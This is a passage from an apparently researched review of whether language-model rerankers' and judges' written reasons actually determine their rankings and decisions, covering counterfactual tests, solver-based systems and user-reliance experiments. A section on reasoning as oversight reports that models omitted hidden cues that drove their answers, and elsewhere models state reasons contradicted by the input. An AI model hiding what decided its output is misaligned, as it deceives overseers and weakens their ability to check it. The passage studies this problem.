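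Reasoning didn't make the largest model worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. On all five MS MARCO test sets, a larger share of the passages it accepted were highly relevant with reasoning on than with it off. The problem was that its scores bunched at the extremes. On the 2019 test set, the standard reranker gave 11.4 per cent of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9. The reasoning reranker gave almost none a score in that range, and scored 29 per cent above 0.9. With its reasoning switched off, it gave 21.4 per cent a score in the middle range. Jedidi and colleagues conclude that reasoning prevents the model from expressing partial relevance, which a ranking needs.

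This also limits what the text can explain. If 29 of 100 passages score above 0.9, the texts for the whole top ten may end in "true". The order of those ten then depends on tiny differences between scores, such as 0.999 and 0.998. A text about a single passage may explain why it scored highly, but not why it scored slightly higher than another, so the pharmacist who asks why B ranks above A needs a pairwise explanation.

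Averaging the scores from eight texts restored some mid-range scores and raised the largest model's results to 59.2 on MS MARCO and 30.7 on BRIGHT, both still below the standard reranker's. Averaging also complicates the explanation, because no single text accounts for the final score. The jammed-finger passage scored 0.877 with this method, and a user shown one of its eight texts wouldn't know the conclusions in the other seven.

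The results on MS MARCO may exaggerate how much reasoning worsens ranking, because the measure counts ungraded passages as irrelevant. Weller and colleagues found that Rank1 often put ungraded passages in its top ten on the 2019 test. When they graded these passages themselves, the smallest Rank1 model's score rose from 66.1 to 78.6, while that of a comparable model without reasoning text rose only from 76.2 to 76.9. Independent assessors would have been better, since Weller and colleagues developed Rank1.

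### Putting the verdict before the text

A year later, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tried to fix the reasoning rerankers. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models and more training data did not close the gap.

They then tried three remedies on the newer Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts made the reasoning models about as accurate as the standard ones at classifying passages, but their rankings still trailed by 0.3 to 3.7 points. Training on grades from 0 to 4 helped both kinds of model. On the 2019 test, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.7 with written reasoning and 73.3 without it. The third remedy was to have a separate model read the finished reasoning and give the score, which still left the reasoning models 0.4 to 7.9 points behind.

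Their most revealing experiment compared two scores from the same output. Chen and colleagues trained a model to give its verdict, write its text and then give the verdict again. The two verdicts always matched, so the text never turned a "true" into a "false". But the scores behind the verdicts differed, and ranking by the first gave better results:

| Test | Ranked by the verdict before the text | Ranked by the verdict after the text |
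|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 2019 | 72.7 | 68.2 |
| MS MARCO, 2020 | 69.2 | 66.0 |
| BRIGHT | 22.0 | 19.5 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model loses information when it turns many fine distinctions into words. This loss may change the order of two similar passages, but it doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict. They offer this as a heuristic account and leave open whether another design could avoid the problem.

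A developer who wanted the best ranking from this model would use the first score and could still show users the text. But the model would have written the text after that score, so the text could not have influenced it. The text would be a reconstruction, like the explanations Wick and Thompson proposed for expert systems, even though it would look exactly like reasoning that led to the score.

### Where reasoning helps on hard queries

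BRIGHT contains 1,384 queries in 12 sets, covering subjects such as biology, economics, programming and mathematics. Matching words is often not enough to find the right passage. One query, for example, quotes an article's claim that heat does not attract insects to lamps and asks whether the article's argument is sound.

Weller and colleagues reported that their three Rank1 models scored between 27.5 and 29.4 on these queries, while three older rerankers that write no text scored between 13.7 and 16.8. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning, because the rerankers also used different base models and training data. Jedidi and colleagues trained a standard 7-billion-parameter reranker on Rank1's data, and it scored 31.0 without writing anything, so most of Rank1's advantage probably came from its base model or its data.

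Reasoning about the query before the first search had a much clearer benefit. BM25 scored 14.8 on BRIGHT with the original queries and 26.5 when it searched with reasoning that GPT-4o had written about them. That reasoning can add words that appear in a relevant passage but not in the query.

The 2026 results from Chen and colleagues show that the effect on reranking depends on the model and its training. These are some of their BRIGHT scores:

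| Model | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, no ranking training | 11.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, no ranking training | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, trained | 22.1 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, trained | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion, trained | 24.6 | 23.0 |

Written reasoning helped the smaller untrained model considerably and one trained model slightly, but the strongest model in the table did better without it. The figures come from matched models and are not the highest scores achieved on BRIGHT.

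All of these are pointwise rerankers. A listwise reranker can compare passages in its written reasoning, and it can order them without first judging each one "true" or "false". REARANK scored 17.7 on BRIGHT with reasoning and 16.4 without, and 72.0 and 68.2 on MS MARCO. But Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off by changing the prompt, and REARANK had learned to rank with the reasoning prompt, so some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar prompt. Qwen3-32B, a general model with a built-in switch for reasoning, gained only 0.4 points on BRIGHT and 0.6 on MS MARCO when reasoning was on.

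REARANK's BRIGHT scores are lower than Rank1's partly because REARANK reranked the results BM25 found using the original queries, so the scores don't show which reranker is better.

### Replacing the text in Re3Rank

Switching the text off shows whether it matters, but not which parts matter. *RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) went further by replacing the text with other words while keeping the question, the passages and the scoring model the same.

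In Re3Rank, one model reads the question and 50 passages and writes a text about them. A second model reads all of this, and its attention, rather than a stated verdict, determines the ranking. Each passage's score is the average attention that two selected attention heads direct from the words of the text to the words of that passage. Because attention varies continuously, the scores can express partial relevance. Yan and colleagues trained both models together to reduce errors in the final ranking.

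Across nine test sets, the version with 4 billion parameters averaged 82.2 on NDCG@10. A reranker of the same size that instead measured attention from the question averaged 79.1, and a listwise reasoning reranker with 32 billion parameters averaged 78.3. So a system can produce reasoning text and rank passages very well when it doesn't have to judge each one as a yes or a no.

For the replacement tests, Yan and colleagues mainly report Recall@3, the share of the relevant passages among the 50 that reach the top three:

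| What the scoring model read in place of the text | Recall@3 | Change from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 76.70 | |
| The text without verbatim excerpts from the passages | 76.66 | −0.04 |
| The text without passage numbers | 76.65 | −0.05 |
| The text without the names needed to answer the question | 76.11 | −0.59 |
| The question, once | 75.27 | −1.43 |
| A neutral sentence, repeated to the length of the text | 74.50 | −2.20 |
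| The text written for another question | 70.82 | −5.88 |

The text clearly affects the ranking, since nothing else changed between the rows. The full text scored 1.43 points higher than the question alone and 1.13 points higher than the question repeated to the same length, so its advantage doesn't come merely from giving the model more words. Text about another question did much worse than a neutral sentence, which means its content misdirected the scoring model.

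But most of the ranking doesn't depend on what the text says. The neutral sentence, "Let me look through the retrieved chunks", contains no information about the question, yet it scored 74.50 points, compared with 76.70 for the full text. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the way the model represents each word. The representation also draws on everything before that word, including the question and all the passages, so the attention heads can get useful information even from an empty sentence. Training raised the neutral sentence's score by 14.13 points and the full text's by only 8.75. The scoring model had learned to find relevant passages from the positions where the text appears, regardless of the words there.

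Most of the benefit also came from the start of the text. With the question in its usual place in the prompt, removing all the text lowered Recall@3 by 4.51 points. The first 64 tokens, or word pieces, recovered 67 per cent of that loss, though the full text averaged 881 tokens.

### Why a causal text can still mislead its reader

Verbatim excerpts are the easiest part of the text for a pharmacist to check, because she can compare them with the passages. But she could confirm every excerpt and still learn little about what produced the ranking. When Yan and colleagues removed the excerpts, the average text shrank from 881 to 535 tokens, with no measurable effect on Recall@3. Excerpts may still have mattered for individual questions, and replacing them with false ones, which the researchers did not do, might have had a larger effect than removing them.

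Names had more influence. Some questions depend on a name they don't contain. Answering where a film's director was born, for example, requires a passage about the director, whom the question doesn't name. When the researchers replaced the whole text with the question and the necessary names that the text had mentioned, an average of 20 tokens, Recall@3 rose to 77.78. A language model had used the correct answers to pick out the names, so no real system could do this reliably. But the result suggests that a few names can improve the ranking more than the hundreds of words of argument around them.

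A human reader, by contrast, follows the argument, and would expect a sentence such as "Passage 7 names the right director but gives the wrong birthplace" to push passage 7 down the list. But the score measures how much attention the passage receives, so the sentence could push the passage up by directing attention to it. Yan and colleagues did not test sentences of this kind, so their results don't show whether their model handles them correctly.

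The results also do not show that the text is true. The model that writes it was trained only to reduce ranking error, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee good language or readability. They leave the correctness of the texts for future work. Two texts with the same names could produce similar rankings even if one gave a sound argument and the other a false one. Only a counterfactual test could show whether a particular reason determined the order.

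In a separate comparison, GPT-6.1-sol, a general-purpose model, ranked the same passages better than Re3Rank did, scoring 84.9 on NDCG@10. Its prompt asked only for ten passage numbers, so a user would have received the better ranking without any reasons.

### What REARANK's developers checked

The developers of these rerankers nevertheless present the text as a benefit to users. Weller and colleagues write that users can audit Rank1's reasoning, and Zhuang and colleagues write that they observed "qualitatively" that reasoning makes Rank-R1's results easier to explain. Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim. They report that they evaluated REARANK's text manually, found it to be of high quality, and concluded that it helps make the output trustworthy.

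They support this with one illustrated example from BRIGHT's biology questions. They don't report how many texts they read, who judged them, what counted as high quality or how often the judges disagreed. They also list as a limitation that nobody has formally evaluated the quality or faithfulness of the explanations, which may contain "a certain degree of hallucination". The manual check is therefore the developers' own favourable impression, and weak evidence even that the texts describe the passages correctly.

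Biologists could settle that narrower point with a larger check of the same kind, reading several hundred texts beside the passages and counting the false statements. They still couldn't tell by reading whether the stated reasons had determined the order. REARANK's better results with reasoning switched on are stronger evidence that the text has some influence, but that experiment doesn't show which statements matter.

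To support a claim about trustworthiness, the check would also have to include bad rankings. REARANK scored 17.7 out of 100 on BRIGHT, so many of its lists there were far from ideal, partly because the first search had missed relevant passages. If the texts for those lists read as well as the texts for good ones, a biologist couldn't tell from the quality of the text that a ranking was wrong.

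## Since 2023: testing whether the stated reasons decide the ranking

Researchers can test whether a reranker's stated reasons determined its ranking by altering the passages and running the model again. Suppose the hospital pharmacist's tool ranks passage C below passage B, and the stated reason is that C lacks a dose for patients with kidney disease. A tester can add such a dose to C and see whether C moves up. Researchers have applied counterfactual tests like this one to language models' stated reasons since about 2023, and several studies from 2026 show both what the tests can detect and how easily they mislead.

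### Changing one fact and running the model again

The test has four steps:

1. The tester picks out the fact that the stated reason depends on. Here it is that C gives no dose for kidney patients.
2. The tester changes that fact and nothing else, by adding the sentence "Patients with kidney disease take 5 mg" to C.
3. The tester checks that the altered passage makes sense. If C also reports that its trial excluded kidney patients, it now contradicts itself, and the model may react to the contradiction instead of the dose.
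4. The tester runs the model again with the same question and the same other passages, and compares the two orders.

Two more runs help to interpret the result. Running the model again on the original passages shows whether its order is stable when nothing changes. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to C, perhaps about the conference venue, shows whether any extra text would move it. If C rises only when the tester adds the dose, the content of that sentence made the difference. C's score might also increase without C overtaking B, so the tester should compare scores as well as ranks if the tool provides them.

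A negative result is harder to interpret, because several reasons may each be enough for the same decision. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives an example from the rules for American public housing. A family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars the family from admission. Gemma-4-12B, an open language model, received the rules and the application and explained the refusal by citing the family's assets. If the family meets every other condition, the rules produce these decisions:

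| Net assets | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| above the limit | yes | refusal |
| below the limit | yes | refusal |
| above the limit | no | refusal |
| below the limit | no | admission |

The last two rows show that the assets matter once the home is removed from the application, so a tester would have to remove the home before changing the assets. A tester who only lowers the assets moves from the first row to the second, sees no change, and may wrongly conclude that the stated reason was false. Similarly, C may rank below B both because it lacks a dose and because it is only a conference abstract, in which case adding the dose alone would change nothing.

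The explanation is true, but a family that acted on it would receive a second refusal. Changing the cited facts can reverse a refusal only if they include a fact from every sufficient reason. Here the sufficient reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation has to cite both. Arunkumar checked this condition in seven rule systems for benefits and computer access. In six of them, at least 95 per cent of the refusals with several reasons would stand if only the facts in one correct reason changed. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact about the user's role, so citing any one of them was enough to meet the condition. These percentages cover every combination of facts the rules allow, so they don't measure how often real applicants have several reasons against them.

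Arunkumar also collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. Some explained refusals that had several reasons, and 17,859 of these cited at least one correct reason in full. In 37 per cent of those 17,859 cases, an applicant who acted on the explanation would still have been refused. Rules made all the decisions and the models only explained them, so the figure measures how often the explanations were incomplete, not how the models reason.

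### Judges that change their verdict with the label

A tester can also change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the ranking changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with language models that rank two summaries of a document and justify the order in a few sentences. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on a set of 1,000 summaries.

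The irrelevant cue was a label attributing each summary to a language model or to older software. The judges saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge, or swapped labels that the researchers then corrected. Most tests used two paraphrases of the same content, written by one language model, so a tie was the sensible verdict regardless of the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of judging summaries. In the simplest, the judge gave a verdict and a brief reason. In another, it assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the strictest, it wrote notes on these criteria with quotations from the texts, then had to score the summaries using only those notes.

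| Way of judging | Ties when there were no labels | Verdicts that changed when the labels were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief reason | almost none | 76–85% |
| Criteria, then verdict | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Quoted evidence, then scores, then verdict | 82–94% | 5–22% |

The ranges cover the five judges. Correcting the labels did not change either summary, so a judge that changed its verdict had not relied on the texts alone. Any explanation that mentioned only the summaries' accuracy or fluency would have left out part of the cause.

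Fixing the evidence in advance greatly reduced these changes. Frequent ties may explain some of the improvement, since a judge that rates two summaries equal has no preference to revise. But ties can't explain all of it. When there were no labels, the judges that used criteria without fixed evidence also called most pairs a tie, yet they changed their verdicts about as often as the simplest judges.

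Working through criteria even made the judges easier to mislead in another test. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 30 to 55 per cent of the simplest judges' explanations used wording that matched this cue, for instance by treating length as a virtue. The share was 48 to 70 per cent for judges that used criteria, and 15 to 26 per cent for those that had to quote evidence first. An explanation with a heading for each criterion can therefore still count padding in a summary's favour, though it may look more thorough.

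Some other results are harder to interpret. When the simplest judges were given correct labels, every measured shift in their verdicts went towards the order that the labels supported, but almost none did when the labels were swapped. A judge that moved towards the same summary regardless of the labels would also produce this pattern, so the labels changed these judges' verdicts but did not necessarily determine which summary they moved towards.

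Tapwal and colleagues also report puzzling values, 0.75 to 0.81, for how much explanations changed when the verdict stayed the same. The measure is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so these values imply similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6, which would be very surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The researchers give no confidence intervals for any of their results and did not have people check the explanation measures.

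They regard resistance to irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still name the wrong feature of the text as its reason.

### Supplying the fact that a rejected candidate lacks

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had a language model choose among several candidates with short profiles, then name one it had ruled out and the missing fact it gave as the reason. Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact to the candidate's profile and asked the model to choose again.

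In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its explanation was that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because that film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence from another film's profile, saying that the director had died in 2010, and added it to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*. The model then switched to that film and cited the new sentence. It kept its original choice when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season, and when he added either sentence to the profile of a film not mentioned in the explanation.

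The stated reason passed the test in this case, but the model's new choice was a film that the question did not ask about, so a reason can affect a model's choice without being a good reason for it.

The probability the model gave *The Hole in the Wall*, however, rose slightly more with the irrelevant football sentence than with the death date. When Rastogi made the model answer with a single letter, the probability was 0.055 with the original profile, 0.079 with the death date and 0.089 with the football sentence. A test's result can therefore depend on how the tester reads the model's answer.

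Rastogi ran the test on six open models in three groups of cases. In each comparison below, two edits compete, and the table counts the cases in which only one of them made the model choose the edited candidate:

| Edits compared | Only the first edit worked | Only the second edit worked | Significant after correction for 12 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, three models, four candidates | 25 | 7 | yes |
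| The same edits, three other models | 10 | 6 | no |
| The same edits, the original models, six candidates | 32 | 15 | no |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the rejected candidate or to an unmentioned one, six candidates | 36 | 9 | yes |

The top row covers about 380 cases. In more than nine out of ten, supplying the missing fact had the same effect as adding the irrelevant sentence. In the rest, only one edit worked, and it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. This is some evidence that the stated reasons matter, but it comes from few cases.

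The strongest result, in the bottom row, doesn't depend on the content of the reason. The model chose the rejected candidate more often when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to it than it chose an unmentioned candidate with the same sentence added. A rejected candidate is often the runner-up, so almost any change might put it first. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, a tester could mistake this effect for evidence that the stated reason decided the ranking.

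The added facts also differed from the irrelevant sentences in other ways, such as how naturally they fitted the profile. In the one-third of cases where the two fitted about equally well, the missing fact's advantage in the first group shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Rastogi leaves open whether a stated reason caused the original decision, because the model makes a new decision when it reads the altered profile.

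Some false reasons could be caught without an experiment, just by reading the profile. In about 32 per cent of specific rejections, the model's stated reason was that the profile lacked a fact that was there. Software can also introduce errors. In 17.1 per cent of the responses that Rastogi could check, an early version of his program recorded the model's choice as the candidate that the model had just rejected. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

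### Deriving the decision and its reasons together

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for each clinical trial that a search has found. VERDICT derives the decision and its reasons from the same logical formula, rather than testing reasons that a language model has already written. It accepts or rejects each trial but does not rank those it accepts.

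A language model translates the trial's criteria into a formula and extracts the matching facts from the patient's record. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold together, then makes the decision. Take an invented trial and patient:

trial: age ≥ 18 and kidney function ≥ 60 and steroids = no

patient: age = 54, kidney function = 45, steroids = yes

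The trial's conditions conflict with the patient's facts, so the patient is ineligible. The solver keeps the conditions fixed and finds the smallest set of patient facts that would have to change to remove the conflict, which here is kidney function and steroids. VERDICT calls these the pivotal conditions, and a language model writes them up for the doctor.

The solver handles the problem in the housing example because it looks for a complete set of changes. It would not list kidney function alone, since the steroids would still make the patient ineligible. Changing all the pivotal conditions must reverse the decision within the formula, because the solver selects them for that property. MYCIN's traces also came from the computation that produced the advice, but they didn't show what would reverse it.

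The patient's record may not contain every fact the trial requires. VERDICT can fill a gap with a default value from a written policy. If no policy applies, the solver looks for a value that would make the patient eligible, and VERDICT lists that value as an assumption. One test patient was a 65-year-old man with a suspected blood clot in the lung after a hip replacement. VERDICT called him eligible based on his age and listed 12 items for the doctor to confirm, including a scan. ZSPM, a system in which a language model decides directly, rejected him because the record lacked this evidence. Both approaches are reasonable, but the doctor has to know which one produced the answer.

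### How often the decision changed

VERDICT's developers compared it with systems in which a language model makes the whole decision. For each rejected patient, GPT-5 edited the record to remove the stated reasons for rejection. A second run of GPT-5 checked that the edits addressed those reasons, left other relevant facts unchanged, introduced no new reason for rejection and made clinical sense. The system that had rejected the patient then judged each edited record that passed.

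| System | Records that passed the check | Decisions that changed | Rate after a clinician's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 388 | 84.3% | 80.9% |
| Language model that reasons step by step (GPT-4.1) | 866 | 65.0% | 72.7% |
| TrialGPT | 599 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| LLMMatch, told to list the changes needed | 807 | 57.7% | 55.8% |
| LLMMatch | 464 | 48.9% | 51.4% |
| ZSPM | 417 | 26.6% | 24.1% |

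LLMMatch, the developers' own carefully tuned matcher, decides from the text without a formula. In about half the cases, its decision stayed the same after the problems it had cited were removed from the record. Some of these explanations may have been incomplete rather than false, as in the housing example. But when the developers prompted LLMMatch to list the changes that would make the patient eligible, the share of decisions that changed after the record was edited rose only from 48.9 to 57.7 per cent.

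VERDICT's own rate was 84.3 per cent. Its logic guarantees 100 per cent only for changes made inside the formula. In this test the changes were made to the written record, which a language model then had to reread, so mistakes in editing or rereading could have lowered the rate.

VERDICT's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. A clinician checked 15 of the edited records for VERDICT and judged only 7 valid, compared with 15 of 18 for the step-by-step model. The 95 per cent interval for VERDICT's corrected rate, 56 to 95 per cent, contains the step-by-step model's entire interval, 65 to 82 per cent. The experiment also covered only rejected patients, so it did not test whether changing the named conditions would make an eligible patient ineligible.

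### What depends on the translation

A solver can apply a formula correctly and still reach the wrong answer if the formula itself contains a mistake. If the language model wrote "kidney function ≥ 30" when the trial requires 60, VERDICT would accept the patient with a value of 45, provided he took no steroids. Its explanation would correctly state that 45 satisfies the formula's condition. The counterfactual test might not reveal the mistake either, because lowering the value below 30 would reverse the decision as predicted. A doctor would have to compare the formula with the trial's published criteria, so VERDICT links each condition to its source text.

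VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the official labels on 59 of 363 pairs of patient and trial, and its developers examined all 59. Mistranslated criteria caused 10 of the disagreements. In 31 others, VERDICT resolved missing information differently from the people who set the labels. For these, a doctor would learn more from the list of assumptions than from the logical derivation.

Using a formula did not make the decisions less accurate. In another test, on 552 pairs, VERDICT with GPT-4.1 agreed with 90.2 per cent of the reference labels and LLMMatch with 87.9 per cent, although a panel of GPT-5 judges set those labels. The formula also helps apply policies consistently. Even when the developers gave language-model matchers explicit rules for missing information, applied to each criterion separately, the final decisions followed the rules in only 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

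### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also need reasons for their decisions when software flags transactions that may involve money laundering. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate an alert. A language model cites evidence from policies, customer records and transactions. Another module proposes small changes to the case, such as removing a link to a high-risk account, and checks whether they would alter the outcome.

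With these counterfactual checks, the system found a valid change that would reverse the outcome for 58 per cent of alerts, compared with 41 per cent without them. Torres and colleagues also removed an important piece of cited evidence and tested whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its reasons or decision as expected. The success rate on this test rose from 57 to 76 per cent.

The flip rate of 58 per cent is not comparable with the rates for clinical trials. A separate validator, such as a set of rules or a small scoring model, determined whether the outcome changed, so the figure doesn't show how often the language model's own decision would have changed. The module also used the validator to select its proposed changes, so more of them would be expected to pass. The evidence-removal test is more relevant to the language model's reasons because it ran the model again, though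 a model might stop citing a document simply because it is no longer there.

Torres and colleagues used synthetic alerts and transactions, because banks rarely publish real ones. An investigator could still use the system's output as a list of things to check, starting with any account link whose removal would change "escalate" to "dismiss".

### Better results from larger models

Larger models do better at several of these tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model to classify a text, then edit it as little as possible so that the model would classify it differently. They then gave the edited text back to the same model.

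Kalyvas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and its success at reversing its own classification. After they accounted for the task, the model family and the prompt, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Larger models also concentrated their edits on the words that people had marked as evidence.

These results suggest that larger models are better at identifying decisive evidence, but the results may not show that the models have access to how they reach their own decisions. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive. A model can reverse that judgment by changing "dull" to "gripping", but it can predict this effect from the meanings of the words, since any competent reader would react in the same way. Both tasks were also yes-or-no classifications, which are simpler than ranking several candidates.

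When one prompt told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked, but reversed the models' decisions less often. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful, so comparing them with human reasons can't replace running the model again on the edited input.

More capable models also gave more useful explanations in Arunkumar's study. The five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited facts that could reverse the decision in 92 to 99 per cent of refusals with several reasons. Turning on reasoning raised the rate for four open models from 40–77 per cent to 89–99 per cent. The advantage shrank when refusals had four or more independent reasons, with six of the nine models that used reasoning falling below 80 per cent.

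Evidence is mixed on whether a model's explanation helps people predict what it will do next. Rastogi cites a 2024 experiment in which people used explanations to predict a model's answers to altered questions, with low precision, and a later study that reported a better result. An explanation could help with such predictions even if it leaves out part of the cause. For example, a pharmacist who learns that a tool usually favours national guidelines can often guess its next ranking without knowing how it computes scores.

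### Grading how well an explanation reads

Rerunning a model for every stated reason takes time, so developers may prefer an automatic grader that scores the explanation. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, trained models to rank explanations by coherence, factual accuracy and relevance. The explanations concerned whether one sentence follows from another. For each pair of sentences, the researchers combined one human-written explanation with four template-based ones that ranged from good to nonsense.

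For the claim that a man playing guitar on stage is a musician performing, one grader gave the human explanation 0.91 and a sentence about penguins and umbrellas 0.13. An older training method gave them 0.51 and 0.48, a difference too small to be much use in training. Four of the seven graders ordered the test explanations perfectly, but a grader could recognise the templates by their wording, which makes this result less impressive.

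The graders receive the question, its correct label and an explanation, but no information about how any model reached the answer. The top-rated explanations in the training data came from people justifying the label, so they can't describe a model's computation. Such a grader could reward the pharmacist's tool for the plausible but false explanation that B ranks above A because B's wording matches the question more closely.

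Developers can also use the graders' scores as rewards, as Bailleux and colleagues did. Average quality rose to 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for a model trained to write explanations directly, and the error rate fell from 28 to 9 per cent. But the graders' scores, like REARANK's reward, give the model no incentive to report what determined its decision.

A grader's verdict can depend heavily on the question it is asked. When Arunkumar asked language models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they approved nearly every explanation, including those that would have led to another refusal if followed. When he asked a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work, its judgments closely matched the calculated results. The model could work this out because the rules were available. A neural ranker has no such rules, so it usually has to be run to find out whether a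 change would reverse its order.

### Reading the reasoning as a form of oversight

Some developers want people or other models to supervise a language model by reading its reasoning text. This can work when the text reveals a problem. If a recruitment model writes that it ranked an applicant lower because of his age, the employer can reject the ranking without further testing.

An explanation that reveals no problem is much weaker evidence. Tapwal and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models relied on hidden cues but left them out of their written reasoning. In later experiments, newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Training a model to write explanations that graders like could make such omissions more common, if the model earns higher scores by leaving out an embarrassing reason.

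An employer checking a recruitment ranking for bias can't rule out the influence of age or university just because the model's explanation doesn't mention them. They can change an applicant's university while keeping everything else the same, check that the altered application still makes sense, and rank the applicants again. If the order changes, the university affected the ranking, whether or not the model mentioned it.

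## Experiments with users, 2020 to 2026: do explanations expose wrong answers?

A counterfactual test can show whether a stated reason affected a ranking, but the pharmacist still has to decide whether to act on the top passage. Unlike Ye and Johnson's study of auditors, experiments since 2020 have tested for appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. They deliberately include wrong answers and count how often people accept them.

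### Two acceptance rates

Suppose pharmacists accept 70 per cent of a tool's right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. The vendor adds fluent explanations, and the rates rise to 80 and 70 per cent. The pharmacists now trust the tool more and agree with it more often. Whether they make better decisions depends on how often the tool is right:

| Right answers per 100 | Accepted without explanations | Accepted with explanations | Correct decisions without | Correct decisions with |
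|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 70 | 55 |
| 80 | 62 | 78 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 66 | 79 | 70 | 75 |

In the middle row, as in the earlier example of the auditors, the extra acceptances of right and wrong answers cancel out. A vendor whose tool is right 90 per cent of the time could truthfully report an improvement, although the same explanations would do harm with a weaker tool. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers does not depend on the tool's accuracy. It shrinks from 40 points to 10 because the explanations make the pharmacists much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

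*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance by outcomes. If a lender approves two identical loan applications on a system's advice and one borrower defaults, the usual definition treats reliance as appropriate for one loan and inappropriate for the other, even though the decisions were the same. The paper proposes judging whether people defer to the system when it is more likely than they are to be right. That is fairer to someone making a single decision, but counting outcomes over many decisions still shows whether an explanation helps people spot errors.

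### Explanations beside a confidence score

Early experiments often used systems that were far more accurate than the people they advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites one on fake hotel reviews, in which people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. People with the AI's help would therefore have done better by accepting its every suggestion.

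Bansal and colleagues therefore chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions. Participants who had the AI's help saw its suggested answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer.

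On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time working alone, 89 per cent with the AI's suggestion and confidence score, and 88 per cent when an explanation was added. No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the suggestion and confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's first choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

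Book reviews were an exception, where the explanations raised participants' accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about 5 points. Without help, most people could correctly judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that these obvious mistakes taught participants to discount the AI. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, which a pharmacist seldom does.

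Experiments on question answering gave better results. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), more than 500 crowd workers each accepted or rejected 40 answers from a system that searched Wikipedia. Half the answers were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

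When a voice read out only the answer, workers decided correctly whether to accept it 57 per cent of the time. Adding a calibrated confidence score raised this to 68 per cent, and adding the sentence that contained the answer raised it to 76 per cent. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 40 per cent with the score to 34 per cent with the sentence. A longer passage worked best on screen, at 78 per cent, but the figure was only 70 per cent when it was spoken, and nearly two-thirds of listeners found it too long.

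The researchers tested the confidence score on its own only in the spoken version, so part of the advantage of the on-screen passages may come from reading instead of listening. They also left out questions where the answer was right but the passage failed to support it. Such cases occur in everyday use and would make the passages a less reliable guide.

González and colleagues suggest that explanations worked here because they gave people new facts. Highlighted words in a beer review, by contrast, only point to text the person can already read. People still accepted about three in ten wrong answers with the best explanation. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a plausible passage about his birth and work as a friar that doesn't mention adoption. Explanations of this kind accounted for 60 to 65 per cent of the errors one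 of the researchers classified.

### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

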